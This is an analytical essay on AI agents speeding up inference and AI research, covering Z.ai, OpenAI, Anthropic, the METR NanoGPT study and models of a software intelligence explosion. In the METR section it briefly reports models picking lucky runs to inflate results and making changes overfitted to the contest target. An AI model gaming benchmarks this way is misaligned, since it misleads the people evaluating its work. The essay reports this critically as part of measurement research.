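By 2026, companies were reporting on AI that worked on systems they meant to use. One of the most detailed accounts concerns Z.ai, which moved GLM-5.3-Flash onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Software for these chips was less mature than Nvidia's, and Z.ai gave part of the job to an agent running on another of its models, GLM-5.3. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered the project in *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM*. Two weeks after its first run on the chips, the model was handling all its production traffic, and throughput had risen 3.2-fold.

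An agent that learns only that throughput has dropped by 20 per cent can't tell where the problem is. Z.ai's engineers therefore built what they call "dense feedback", which lets the agent check one component's output, see where time is spent or run a small experiment. The agent found that one decode kernel was repeating the same calculation four times. Reorganising the work made that kernel 1.71 times as fast.

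The agent also noticed that the system was waiting for transfers of the KV cache that should have overlapped with other communication. It traced the delay through Python and C++ code to a lock that part of the program failed to release. The fix reduced the overhead from more than 30 per cent in some cases to less than 1 per cent. In another part of the system, the agent found rounding errors that built up over long contexts. Flash Linear Attention, a public software project, has accepted the correction, so outsiders can inspect at least this part of its work.

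These fixes account for only part of the 3.2-fold gain. Removing a 30 per cent overhead makes a system 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, depending on whether the 30 per cent is measured against the running time with or without the overhead. If the decode kernel took a tenth of the running time, speeding it up would add about 4 per cent. That leaves at least a twofold gain from other changes, such as storing the cache at lower precision and dividing the model differently among the chips. The agent helped with the wider project, but 华尔街见闻 doesn't separate the agent's share of those changes from the engineers'.

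Z.ai measured the gain from the first version that ran on the new chips. Steven Byrnes guesses that engineers can improve on a hasty first version 20-fold, so a skilled human team could plausibly have achieved a threefold gain, although two weeks is quick.

Engineers set the agent's goals, built its feedback tools and reviewed risky changes. Tang Jie, the chief scientist for GLM, said the result was still far from recursive self-improvement, but that a minimal loop had appeared in which the model improves the system and the system serves the model. But GLM-5.3 improved the system that serves a sibling model. The loop closes if the same changes make GLM-5.3 cheaper to run, or if the cheaper sibling model can take over some of the agent's work.

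OpenAI used AI earlier, while designing its Jalapeño inference chip. It credits its models with helping the team get from initial design to tapeout in nine months. Tapeout is when a finished design goes to the factory. The models explored possible designs, shortened rounds of testing and improved the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long the team would have taken without them, so we can't tell how much time AI saved.

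The evidence on Jalapeño's software is better. OpenAI's engineers used the company's coding agent, Codex, to get three open-weight models running well on the chip within two months. For selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in one of the models, GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' existing code. Expert code is a harder baseline to beat than plain PyTorch, although the chip was new and the experts may not have had long to tune their code.

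OpenAI notes that these figures apply only to the selected blocks. If those blocks took half of the model's running time, the whole model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI also chose which blocks to publish, and a company is unlikely to pick blocks where its AI did badly. Jalapeño as a whole did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems at peak throughput, but that advantage comes from the entire design. When OpenAI published these results in August 2026, it had not yet put the chip into service.

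Another OpenAI saving came from software alone, and even less is known about who was responsible. In June 2026, OpenAI engineers told colleagues that they had cut inference costs by more than half, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users*, which relied on a report by The Information. They had applied the changes to people using ChatGPT without an account, and now needed only a few hundred Nvidia chips to serve them. The earlier number of chips and the methods are unknown. These visitors can use very few of ChatGPT's features, so the full product might not benefit as much.

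The Decoder credits the engineers and doesn't mention AI. The engineers may still have used it, since their colleagues were using Codex to program Jalapeño that year. The halving is some evidence that large software savings were still available in 2026, but it doesn't indicate how many of them AI can find.

### What people would have achieved for the same money

A company deciding whether to use agents or engineers needs to know what each would achieve with the same budget. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent working alone and a human produce the same improvement. Agents tend to find some quick gains and then stall, while people keep finding more, so the agent is better value below the horizon and the human above it. Running the agent a second time doesn't help if it finds the same gains again.

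The researchers measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest is about training, but like much work on inference, it consists of speeding up a program that other people have already tuned. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

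To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and saved 9.8 per cent in total. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record in the contest. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent saved, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It estimated that everyone's work on the contest totalled 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000.

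They then let six models work alone for up to five days, on budgets of up to $10,000 that included chip time. The models started from a March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when the researchers reran the final programs, because training times vary slightly from run to run and these two models had picked out lucky runs. The two newest models made small but real improvements.

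| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved, after repeat tests | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Share of the saving worth keeping | About 60% | About 50% |
| Horizon if people charge $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people charge $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people charge $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer judged which changes were worth keeping. GPT-5.5 had studied its timing logs and rewritten the code that loads the training data, and the maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs". The maintainer rejected one change from each AI model for being tuned too closely to the contest's target. GPT-5.5's rejected change froze part of the model being trained once it had almost reached that target.

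Excluding the rejected changes, Opus 4.8 saved about 0.9 per cent. At $2,500 per 1 per cent, people would have made the same saving for about $2,250, much less than the agent's full budget. However, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would be much cheaper, but doubts that it would change the largest speed-up the agents could reach.

The table shows how much the horizon depends on the price of human work, which METR may have set too low. Its estimate leaves out the $3,000 to $4,000 that each of the two contestants spent on chips, and most of their background thinking, which one of them put at about 500 hours over the year. A higher price would lengthen the horizon. The starting program also already included at least one AI-written improvement, which may have left fewer easy gains for the agents.

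Engineers usually work alongside agents, and a mixed team could do better than either would alone. The study also omits newer models. The Decoder lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and notes that Anthropic says Opus 5 needs 26 per cent fewer steps on average for similar performance. The result is therefore good evidence that the models METR tested could add little on their own to well-tuned code, but weak evidence of what newer models can do.

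### Six questions to ask about a reported gain

1. How good was the starting point? Claude Mythos Preview's speed-up in Anthropic's exercise was about 52-fold, while the best agent on NanoGPT saved 1.5 per cent. They were different models doing different tasks, but much of the gap probably reflects the starting code, since contestants had already made NanoGPT's training 33 times as fast. The most useful baseline is the version that the company would otherwise have kept using.

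2. Does the new version still give the right answers? KernelBench accepts any output within 0.01 of the reference. Z.ai's rounding errors were the kind of problem that a short test can miss, because they grew with the length of the context. A company should test a new kernel on long inputs and unfamiliar sizes, then check the quality of the whole model. Someone should also time the winning version again after the search ends, as METR did.

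3. Did one part get faster, or the whole system? A kernel's speed-up means little without the share of running time that the old kernel took. Agents gain less than the whole model does, because they also wait for tests.

4. Is the change in use? Real traffic mixes long and short prompts and goes through busy and quiet periods, while a benchmark may repeat one request of fixed size. Google's scheduling rule had survived more than a year of real use, which is stronger evidence than a good result on a test machine.

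5. How much did the search cost? In one of Zhipu's tests, on a database search program, Claude Opus 4.6 had set the previous best score in a standard run of 50 rounds. GLM-5.1 reached about six times that score, but it had unlimited attempts and used more than 600. For large companies, the cost of a search may hardly matter. METR calculated that optimising a plain PyTorch program with o3-mini paid for itself after 27 hours of use on an H100. A company running the program on 100,000 of those chips would reach that point in about a second, although a company of that size would be unlikely to start from such slow code.

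6. What did people contribute? They may have picked the target, built the test, suggested the method or rejected bad changes. The agent may also have borrowed its ideas, as Z.ai's did when it learned kernel techniques from public code. In the NanoGPT contest, METR estimated that an original improvement took people about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent as one copied from elsewhere. An agent that applies a known method has therefore probably saved its colleagues less work than one that invents something.

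A company could answer much of the last question by switching off the AI agent's changes and measuring again. Suppose throughput has risen 3.2-fold, but is only twice the original without the agent's code. The agent's changes then multiplied throughput by 1.6. But if the engineers could have reached 3.2 on their own in six weeks instead of two, the agent sped up the research by four weeks. The company gets its extra agents a month earlier, and whether that leads to the next improvement depends on what those agents work on during that month.

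## Following the gain into research output

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels that run OpenAI's models for customers, which together with other kernel work cut the cost of serving by 20 per cent. It also reports that Sol ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, the small helper used in speculative decoding, and raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 per cent. A 20 per cent cut in cost lets the same chips do 1.25 times as much work. If the second gain comes on top of the first and applies to the whole system, they can do about 1.44 times as much.

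OpenAI could therefore have run 1.25 to 1.44 times as many research agents on the chips its agents already used. It didn't report doing so. Demand for its models was growing faster than its capacity, and it wrote that it looked forward to passing the improvements on to customers. The effect of a gain like this on research depends on how the company uses the freed capacity.

### Seven uses for a saving

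| Use of the saving | What research gets | Does the model become more capable? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agents at once | More labour | No | Duplicated work |
| Faster agents | Shorter chains of dependent steps | No | Waiting for experiments and people |
| Longer reasoning for the same money | Better answers from the same weights | In use, but the weights don't change | Problems that more thinking can't solve |
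| Cheaper reinforcement learning | More attempts to learn from | Yes | Supply of good problems and reliable grading |
| Cheaper evaluation and synthetic data | Clearer test results, more training text | Synthetic data can help directly, evaluation only indirectly | Quality of the tests and the text |
| Chips moved to experiments or training | More tests, or a larger model | Yes, if the tests or the training succeed | Number of chips that inference was using |
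| More revenue | More chips later | Only through what the chips do | Demand and delivery times |

The difference between quantity and capability matters because some research tasks still need a person. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency raises the amount of research that each unit of compute supplies, while capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. He treats the tasks as complements, so doing more of one kind can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If a project takes 100 hours of work and only a person can do 20 of them, unlimited agents would let the same staff finish at most five times as many projects. Running more copies of the same agent moves the company closer to that limit, but raising the limit requires a more capable agent that can do some of those 20 hours.

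A company can also run more agents for the same money by choosing a smaller model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results for three versions on an internal collection of AI research tests. Sol, the flagship, scored 57.9 per cent overall. Terra, at half the price per token, scored 56.3, so many research teams might prefer two Terras to one Sol. Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol and scored 41.9, about the same as the older GPT-5.5 at 41.7. But Luna scored only 22.4 on the kernel-writing test, compared with 29.3 for GPT-5.5, so a company that switched from GPT-5.5 to Luna would get more agents, but they would be worse at making inference cheaper.

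Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to turn more efficient inference into a better model, because much of the training consists of generating attempts at problems. In a hypothetical training run, generation takes 70 per cent of the compute and updating the weights takes the other 30. If generation needs only a third as much compute as before, the whole run needs 53 per cent as much, and the same chips can do almost 1.9 times as much training. The extra attempts won't improve the model much if it already solves nearly all the practice problems.

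The benefit for evaluation is smaller but quite useful. A team that runs each test question ten times can run it 30 times for the same money, which reduces the random error from repeated runs by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three). It can then detect smaller improvements, or stop using experiment compute on changes that only seemed to help. For synthetic data, the team can generate three versions of each training example for the same money and keep the best, provided it has a good way to choose.

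The number of chips a company uses for inference limits what it can gain by moving them to experiments. A company with 100 chips might use 30 to run research agents, 50 to run experiments and 20 to train the next model. If inference became three times faster, the same agents would need only ten chips, so the company could move 20 and run 40 per cent more experiments. Even if inference needed no chips, the company could move only 30, enough for 60 per cent more experiments.

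Companies seem to find other work for chips quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

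Revenue is the slowest route. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), argues that more efficient compute makes more work affordable for customers, and that revenue from their growing use pays for further research and infrastructure. A company that passes on a 20 per cent saving in full has to sell 25 per cent more tokens to earn the same revenue. Any extra money then buys chips, which the company may have to order a year or more ahead. This route is not part of a software intelligence explosion, because it increases the number of chips.

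### More copies or faster ones

Extra agents help most when the work divides into separate pieces. Even then they duplicate some of each other's work, which the exponent λ in Whitfill and Wu's equation accounts for. If λ is one half, 1.44 times as many agents make progress 1.2 times as fast. Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI agents. Copies of one model may well duplicate each other's work more than human colleagues do, because they had the same training and tend to try the same things first. A program that assigns each copy a different approach can reduce this.

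OpenAI's "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel by default, gives some idea of how much extra agents help on a single task. In OpenAI's comparison with one agent, the score rose from 88.8 to 91.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, from 90.4 to 92.2 on the web-search test BrowseComp, and from 71.2 to 74.3 on the security test SEC-Bench Pro. The extra agents eliminated between a tenth and just over a quarter of the failures. They also reached strong results sooner, but used more tokens. A laboratory with four unrelated tasks would usually get more done by assigning one agent to each.

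Speed helps with steps that have to happen in order, but only while the model is actually generating text. Consider a ten-week project in which model generation takes 40 per cent of the elapsed time. For the other six weeks, the project is waiting for experiments to finish, for tools to respond or for someone to read the results. If generation becomes three times as fast, its four weeks shrink to 1.33 and the project takes 7.33 weeks. The whole project is then 1.36 times as fast:

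1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/3) = 1.36

With instant generation, the project would still take six weeks, so faster generation can make it at most 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, times as fast. Each tripling of generation speed also helps less than the one before. The second makes the project only another 1.14 times as fast, and the third another 1.05 times.

Some of the remaining six weeks is ordinary software delay, which engineers can reduce. If each request to a model has an extra second of overhead, an agent that makes 30 requests loses half a minute. Developments Today's *Why Faster Agent Loops Matter* reports that such overhead hid part of the benefit of OpenAI's faster inference. When OpenAI kept one connection open for a whole task instead of making a separate call for each step, its agents' loops became about 40 per cent faster.

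Human review is harder to shorten. At Anthropic, checking code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it goes into the codebase, which takes some of the load off human reviewers. But in a test on past incidents at claude.ai, this automated review would have caught only about a third of the bugs responsible.

While one project waits for an experiment, its agents use almost no inference, so the company can use that capacity for another project. Parallel agents can therefore keep a laboratory busy during these waits, but they don't speed up a discovery that depends on five experiments run one after another.

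### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the staff's. The ratio is a poor guide to output because it measures running time. If faster inference lets an agent finish an eight-hour job in four hours, the same job counts as half an agent-workday instead of one.

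In its July announcement of GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting or final share, but a 100-fold rise means it started at 1 per cent or less. Internal use of agentic tokens rose about 22-fold over the same period. Even if all of July's savings had gone to research agents, a 1.44-fold gain would explain little of that rise. OpenAI got most of its extra agent labour by giving agents more compute.

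Better models may have increased use more than cheaper ones did. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's agent spending stayed at about $150 to $165 a day into July, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calculates spending at its public prices, so a more expensive model would also have raised the total.

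Researchers also ran more experiments. The number per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex, and in August 2026 it was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI says it can't credit the agents with the whole increase, because its available compute had also grown a lot. It warns that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that compute may limit progress more as other shortages ease.

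The agents had removed at least one bottleneck. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, and attendance dropped during 2026. One team ended its office hours and used the time to improve its systems.

In November, a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gave success rates for agents working without help. Between March and October, these rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which is the work that would make the next generation of agents cheaper to run.

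That seems to conflict with July's account of Sol rewriting kernels by itself, but a kernel can be tested exactly for correctness, while a change to a serving system can affect scheduling, memory and many kinds of request. OpenAI also chose its July examples because they worked. METR warns that reports of AI contributions to research are biased towards successes and hard to compare with human contributions.

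The success rates are also estimates, because an AI classifier decides whether each task succeeded. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report, points out that staff may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

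OpenAI came closer to measuring the agents' value when it asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If output rises in proportion to headcount, 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, so the agents make a team about 1.67 times as productive. The same calculation for compute gives 1.43. Both figures would be lower if the last 40 per cent of staff, or the last 30 per cent of compute, contributes less than a proportional share of output. Staff were willing to give up a smaller share of compute than of headcount, which suggests that compute was already scarce.

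Anthropic's figures look more dramatic until one reaches the last row.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | More than 80% | Counts code, whatever its value |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts quantity, and some of the work would not otherwise have happened |
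| Research staff's own estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 times as much as without AI | A poll of 130 people judging themselves |
| Company's estimate of the speed of its research, August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not believed to be twice as fast | An internal judgement |

Some of these warnings come from Anthropic itself. In *When AI builds itself*, it says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects the true effect in March to have been somewhat below the fourfold estimate. The figures can all be roughly right. If writing code took half of a project's time and became eight times as fast, with everything else unchanged, the project would be about 1.8 times as fast. The August estimate, which comes from a document about risk and is reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026),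 is probably the best of the four for judging the pace of research.

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company built this index from internal records, such as Slack messages, and that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work this way without finishing any sooner. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that AI systems may end up grading work that AI produced.

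Anthropic has also tested judgement, which more copies of a model can't supply. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and had various models propose a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to the outcome of each session, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, so the improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either score.

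Evidence that OpenAI's models are improving faster is thin. According to the Russian account, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, going back to late 2024, was 14 points a year. The internal figure is about 17 per cent higher, while agent-workdays per researcher rose more than elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7. The two versions of the index cover different periods and perhaps different models, so even the 17 per cent is doubtful. METR points out that capability measures lag behind research, because an idea affects them only once it has gone into a finished model. Many of the agents running in autumn were working on models that OpenAI had not yet released. People had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one specialist in pretraining (the first and largest stage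 of training) said an agent had suggested important ones.

### Counting AI researchers

Forecasts that multiply efficiency by computing power give much larger numbers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how quickly AI research labour would grow once it matched human research labour. They estimate that inference efficiency improves about tenfold a year and inference compute grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives a population of AI researchers that grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent.

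The calculation assumes that companies keep each AI's abilities fixed, use all the extra inference compute to run more copies, and keep the same share of them on research. It also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AIs, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is reasonable but open to disagreement. If λ is one half, 25 times as many researchers would make progress only five times faster.

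Their tenfold figure comes from the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, which they say fell 500-fold in less than three years. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, about 1.35-fold a year by their estimate. Their figure for inference compute already includes the growth in chip capacity, so the efficiency factor should exclude the change in chip prices. Excluding it reduces the efficiency gain to 7.4-fold and the growth in AI researchers to about 18-fold.

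They also argue from theory that doubling effective training compute, which was growing about tenfold a year, very roughly halves the cost of inference at a fixed level of ability. A footnote gives two rules for this conversion. Experiments with a simple board game support a nearly one-to-one exchange, but the standard way of balancing a language model's size against its training data implies that halving the cost of inference takes four times as much effective training compute. By that second rule, a year's tenfold growth makes inference only about 3.2 times cheaper, which happens to be almost exactly the software gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices.

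| Version of the calculation | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in inference compute | Growth in AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Without the fall in chip prices | 7.4 | 2.5 | 18 |
| With a 3.2-fold software gain | 3.2 | 2.5 | 8 |
| With a 3.2-fold software gain and no new chips | 3.2 | 1 | 3.2 |

Only the last row applies to a software intelligence explosion. Even there, the number of AI researchers grows tenfold in two years, which no human research organisation of that size could match by hiring.

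MacAskill and Moorhouse consider their baseline an underestimate, because companies can run smarter AIs instead of more of them. They give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four strong players. They also note that the best researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers. These are good reasons to expect more from better models, but they support the capability routes, because a faster kernel on its own lets companies run more AIs without making them smarter.

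### The supply of experiments

A growing population of AI researchers also needs compute to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace this compute, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. If σ is above one, the two inputs are substitutes, and careful thinking can largely replace extra experiments. If σ is below one, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work.

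The table applies this to a company that increases its research labour and keeps its experiment compute fixed. It uses the same formula as Whitfill and Wu, with equal weight on the two inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No increase | No increase |

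They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured experiments by the raw amount of compute. The estimate was −0.10 when they instead used the number of tests a company could run at close to the size of its best model, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

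The estimates disagree because compute became cheaper while frontier models became much larger. Suppose a chip operation now costs a tenth of what it used to, but the best model takes 100 times as many operations to train. A full-sized test is then ten times more expensive. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If we measure raw compute, that share grew as the price fell, which makes compute look like a substitute for labour. But the price of full-sized tests was rising faster than wages, so measuring those instead suggests that companies couldn't easily replace compute with labour.

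We can't tell from the data which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-sized tests therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which helps explain why the fit looks so good. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 would instead put exploratory compute at roughly nine times the compute for final training runs. A different ratio would do no harm if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

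How much a shortage of experiments limits research probably depends on the kind of research. Kernels are quick and cheap to test, while a new training method may work in a small model and fail in a large one. The shortage is therefore a weaker objection to AI improving inference than to AI improving the models. But even small experiments can cost more than the inference used in the research. In METR's NanoGPT study, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so free inference would have let the same budget pay for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as many runs.

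Tom Davidson quotes Epoch AI's version of the compute objection in his reply to it, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Epoch AI argued that if experiments and insight are complements, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. How long that takes depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate. In their earlier paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, but think there are plausible ways around this.

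One proposed way around the compute limit is to use more efficient algorithms. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at last year's scale with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu answer in a footnote that this doesn't increase the number of tests near the frontier. The company will also use the better algorithms in its next model, and a full-sized test of that model will take as large a share of its chips as before. The proposal therefore works only if researchers can still learn what they need from tests at last year's scale.

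Whitfill and Wu represent this possibility with a number, *x*, that measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size accurately predicts the full-sized result, the company can run 1,000 small tests with the compute of one full-sized test. A constant *x* doesn't change their conclusions. But if AI researchers learn to extrapolate better than people do, *x* rises and each chip yields more useful results.

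More efficient inference can also increase the number of full-sized tests in a way that more efficient training can't. A company that moves chips from its agents to its experiments has more research compute for the same final training run. In the example with 100 chips, a threefold inference gain raised the number of experiments by 40 per cent, whatever their size. The next threefold gain would free fewer than seven of the agents' remaining ten chips and raise the number of experiments by less than 10 per cent.

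## Testing whether the loop sustains itself

Each round of inference gains can allow more research agents to run, but it also uses up some of the easier improvements, so the next round takes more work. The loop speeds up if research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down if it grows more slowly.

### The simplest case

Suppose AI can do every research task and the company buys no more chips. Doubling the efficiency of inference then doubles the number of agents, which doubles the research labour. Eth and Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Each agent writes one paper a month, and efficiency doubles each time the agents have written enough papers. The table extends both versions of the example to a fourth doubling.

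| Doubling | Agents | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months taken | Papers needed (explosion) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the fizzle, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but the number of agents only doubles, so each wait is one and a half times as long as the one before. In the explosion, each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last while the number of agents doubles, so each wait is three-quarters as long as the one before. These shrinking waits add up to eight months, after which efficiency would in theory be infinite, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series.

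The returns to research, *r*, measure this as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, *r* is about 0.63 (ln 2 ÷ ln 3) in the fizzle and about 1.71 (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5) in the explosion. If agents don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so the interval stays constant when *r* is exactly one.

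Software can improve quickly for a while even if the loop eventually fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. With an *r* of 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimates from the past

Human researchers have been improving software for decades, so one can estimate *r* by comparing the growth of their efforts with the growth in efficiency. Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI.

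| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson made the last estimate by dividing a typical algorithm's improvement of 28 per cent a year by the 7 per cent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They don't put much trust in it. They consider image recognition, whose range is 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant field in the table.

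They then raised their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the table leaves out new capabilities and many improvements that developers make after the main training run. But computing power grew quickly throughout the period and may have made many of the discoveries possible, so they cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range leaves open whether the loop would sustain itself.

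None of these figures measures the cost of running a language model. Davidson and Thomas Houlden come closer in an appendix to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their main estimate counts a new capability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies of the AI would. That conversion takes much guesswork, so the appendix considers efficiency alone.

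| Step | Main estimate of *r* | Efficiency only |
|---|---|---|
| Start from training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable models | 2.8 | Left out |
| Convert training efficiency into running efficiency | Not needed | About 1 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Stop the growth of experiment compute | 3 | No cut |
| Keep the scale of the hardware fixed | 1.7 | No cut |
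| Allow for ideas getting harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | No cut |

The conversion step lowers the estimate because when training becomes four times as efficient, models become only two to four times cheaper to run. The next step adds distillation, lower-precision weights, better caching and other methods that mainly make models cheaper to run. Davidson and Houlden conclude that *r* is fairly likely to exceed one even if capability doesn't improve.

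That seems too optimistic for a world with fixed hardware, because the efficiency column leaves out all three cuts in the main estimate. The first two multiply the estimate by about three-quarters and nine-sixteenths, which lowers the range from 1–2 to 0.42–0.84. The cut for experiments may be too large for inference, since kernels take little compute to test, but even without it the range is only 0.56–1.1.

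An older measurement also suggests a lower *r*. Eth and Davidson report that OpenAI found the compute needed to run an image-recognition system at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. The *r* of 1.4 comes from training efficiency that doubled every nine months. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, the slower progress in inference efficiency implies an *r* of about 0.84.

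### Problems with the data and the formula

Tadepalli also lists two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above one. Ho and Whitfill still called for experiments to settle the debate, with good reason.

Research effort is hard to measure because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers and became popular through computer vision research. Counting only papers about language would miss that work, but adding all of computer vision would include a lot of irrelevant research. Counting one company's staff would leave out everyone who works elsewhere. Efficiency data are also limited. For language models, researchers often have only one average growth rate for a whole period, so they have to assume steady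 progress.

The estimate of *r* can depend heavily on which staff are counted. Tadepalli reports that, after ChatGPT came out, staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, while research and engineering staff across the sector grew by about 23 per cent a year. With his estimate of efficiency growth, the faster rate gives an *r* close to one and the slower rate gives four or more.

The formula behind these estimates may also be wrong for this purpose. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of whole economies that grow by a few per cent a year. The formula sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so an infinite number of researchers would make instant progress. In reality, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

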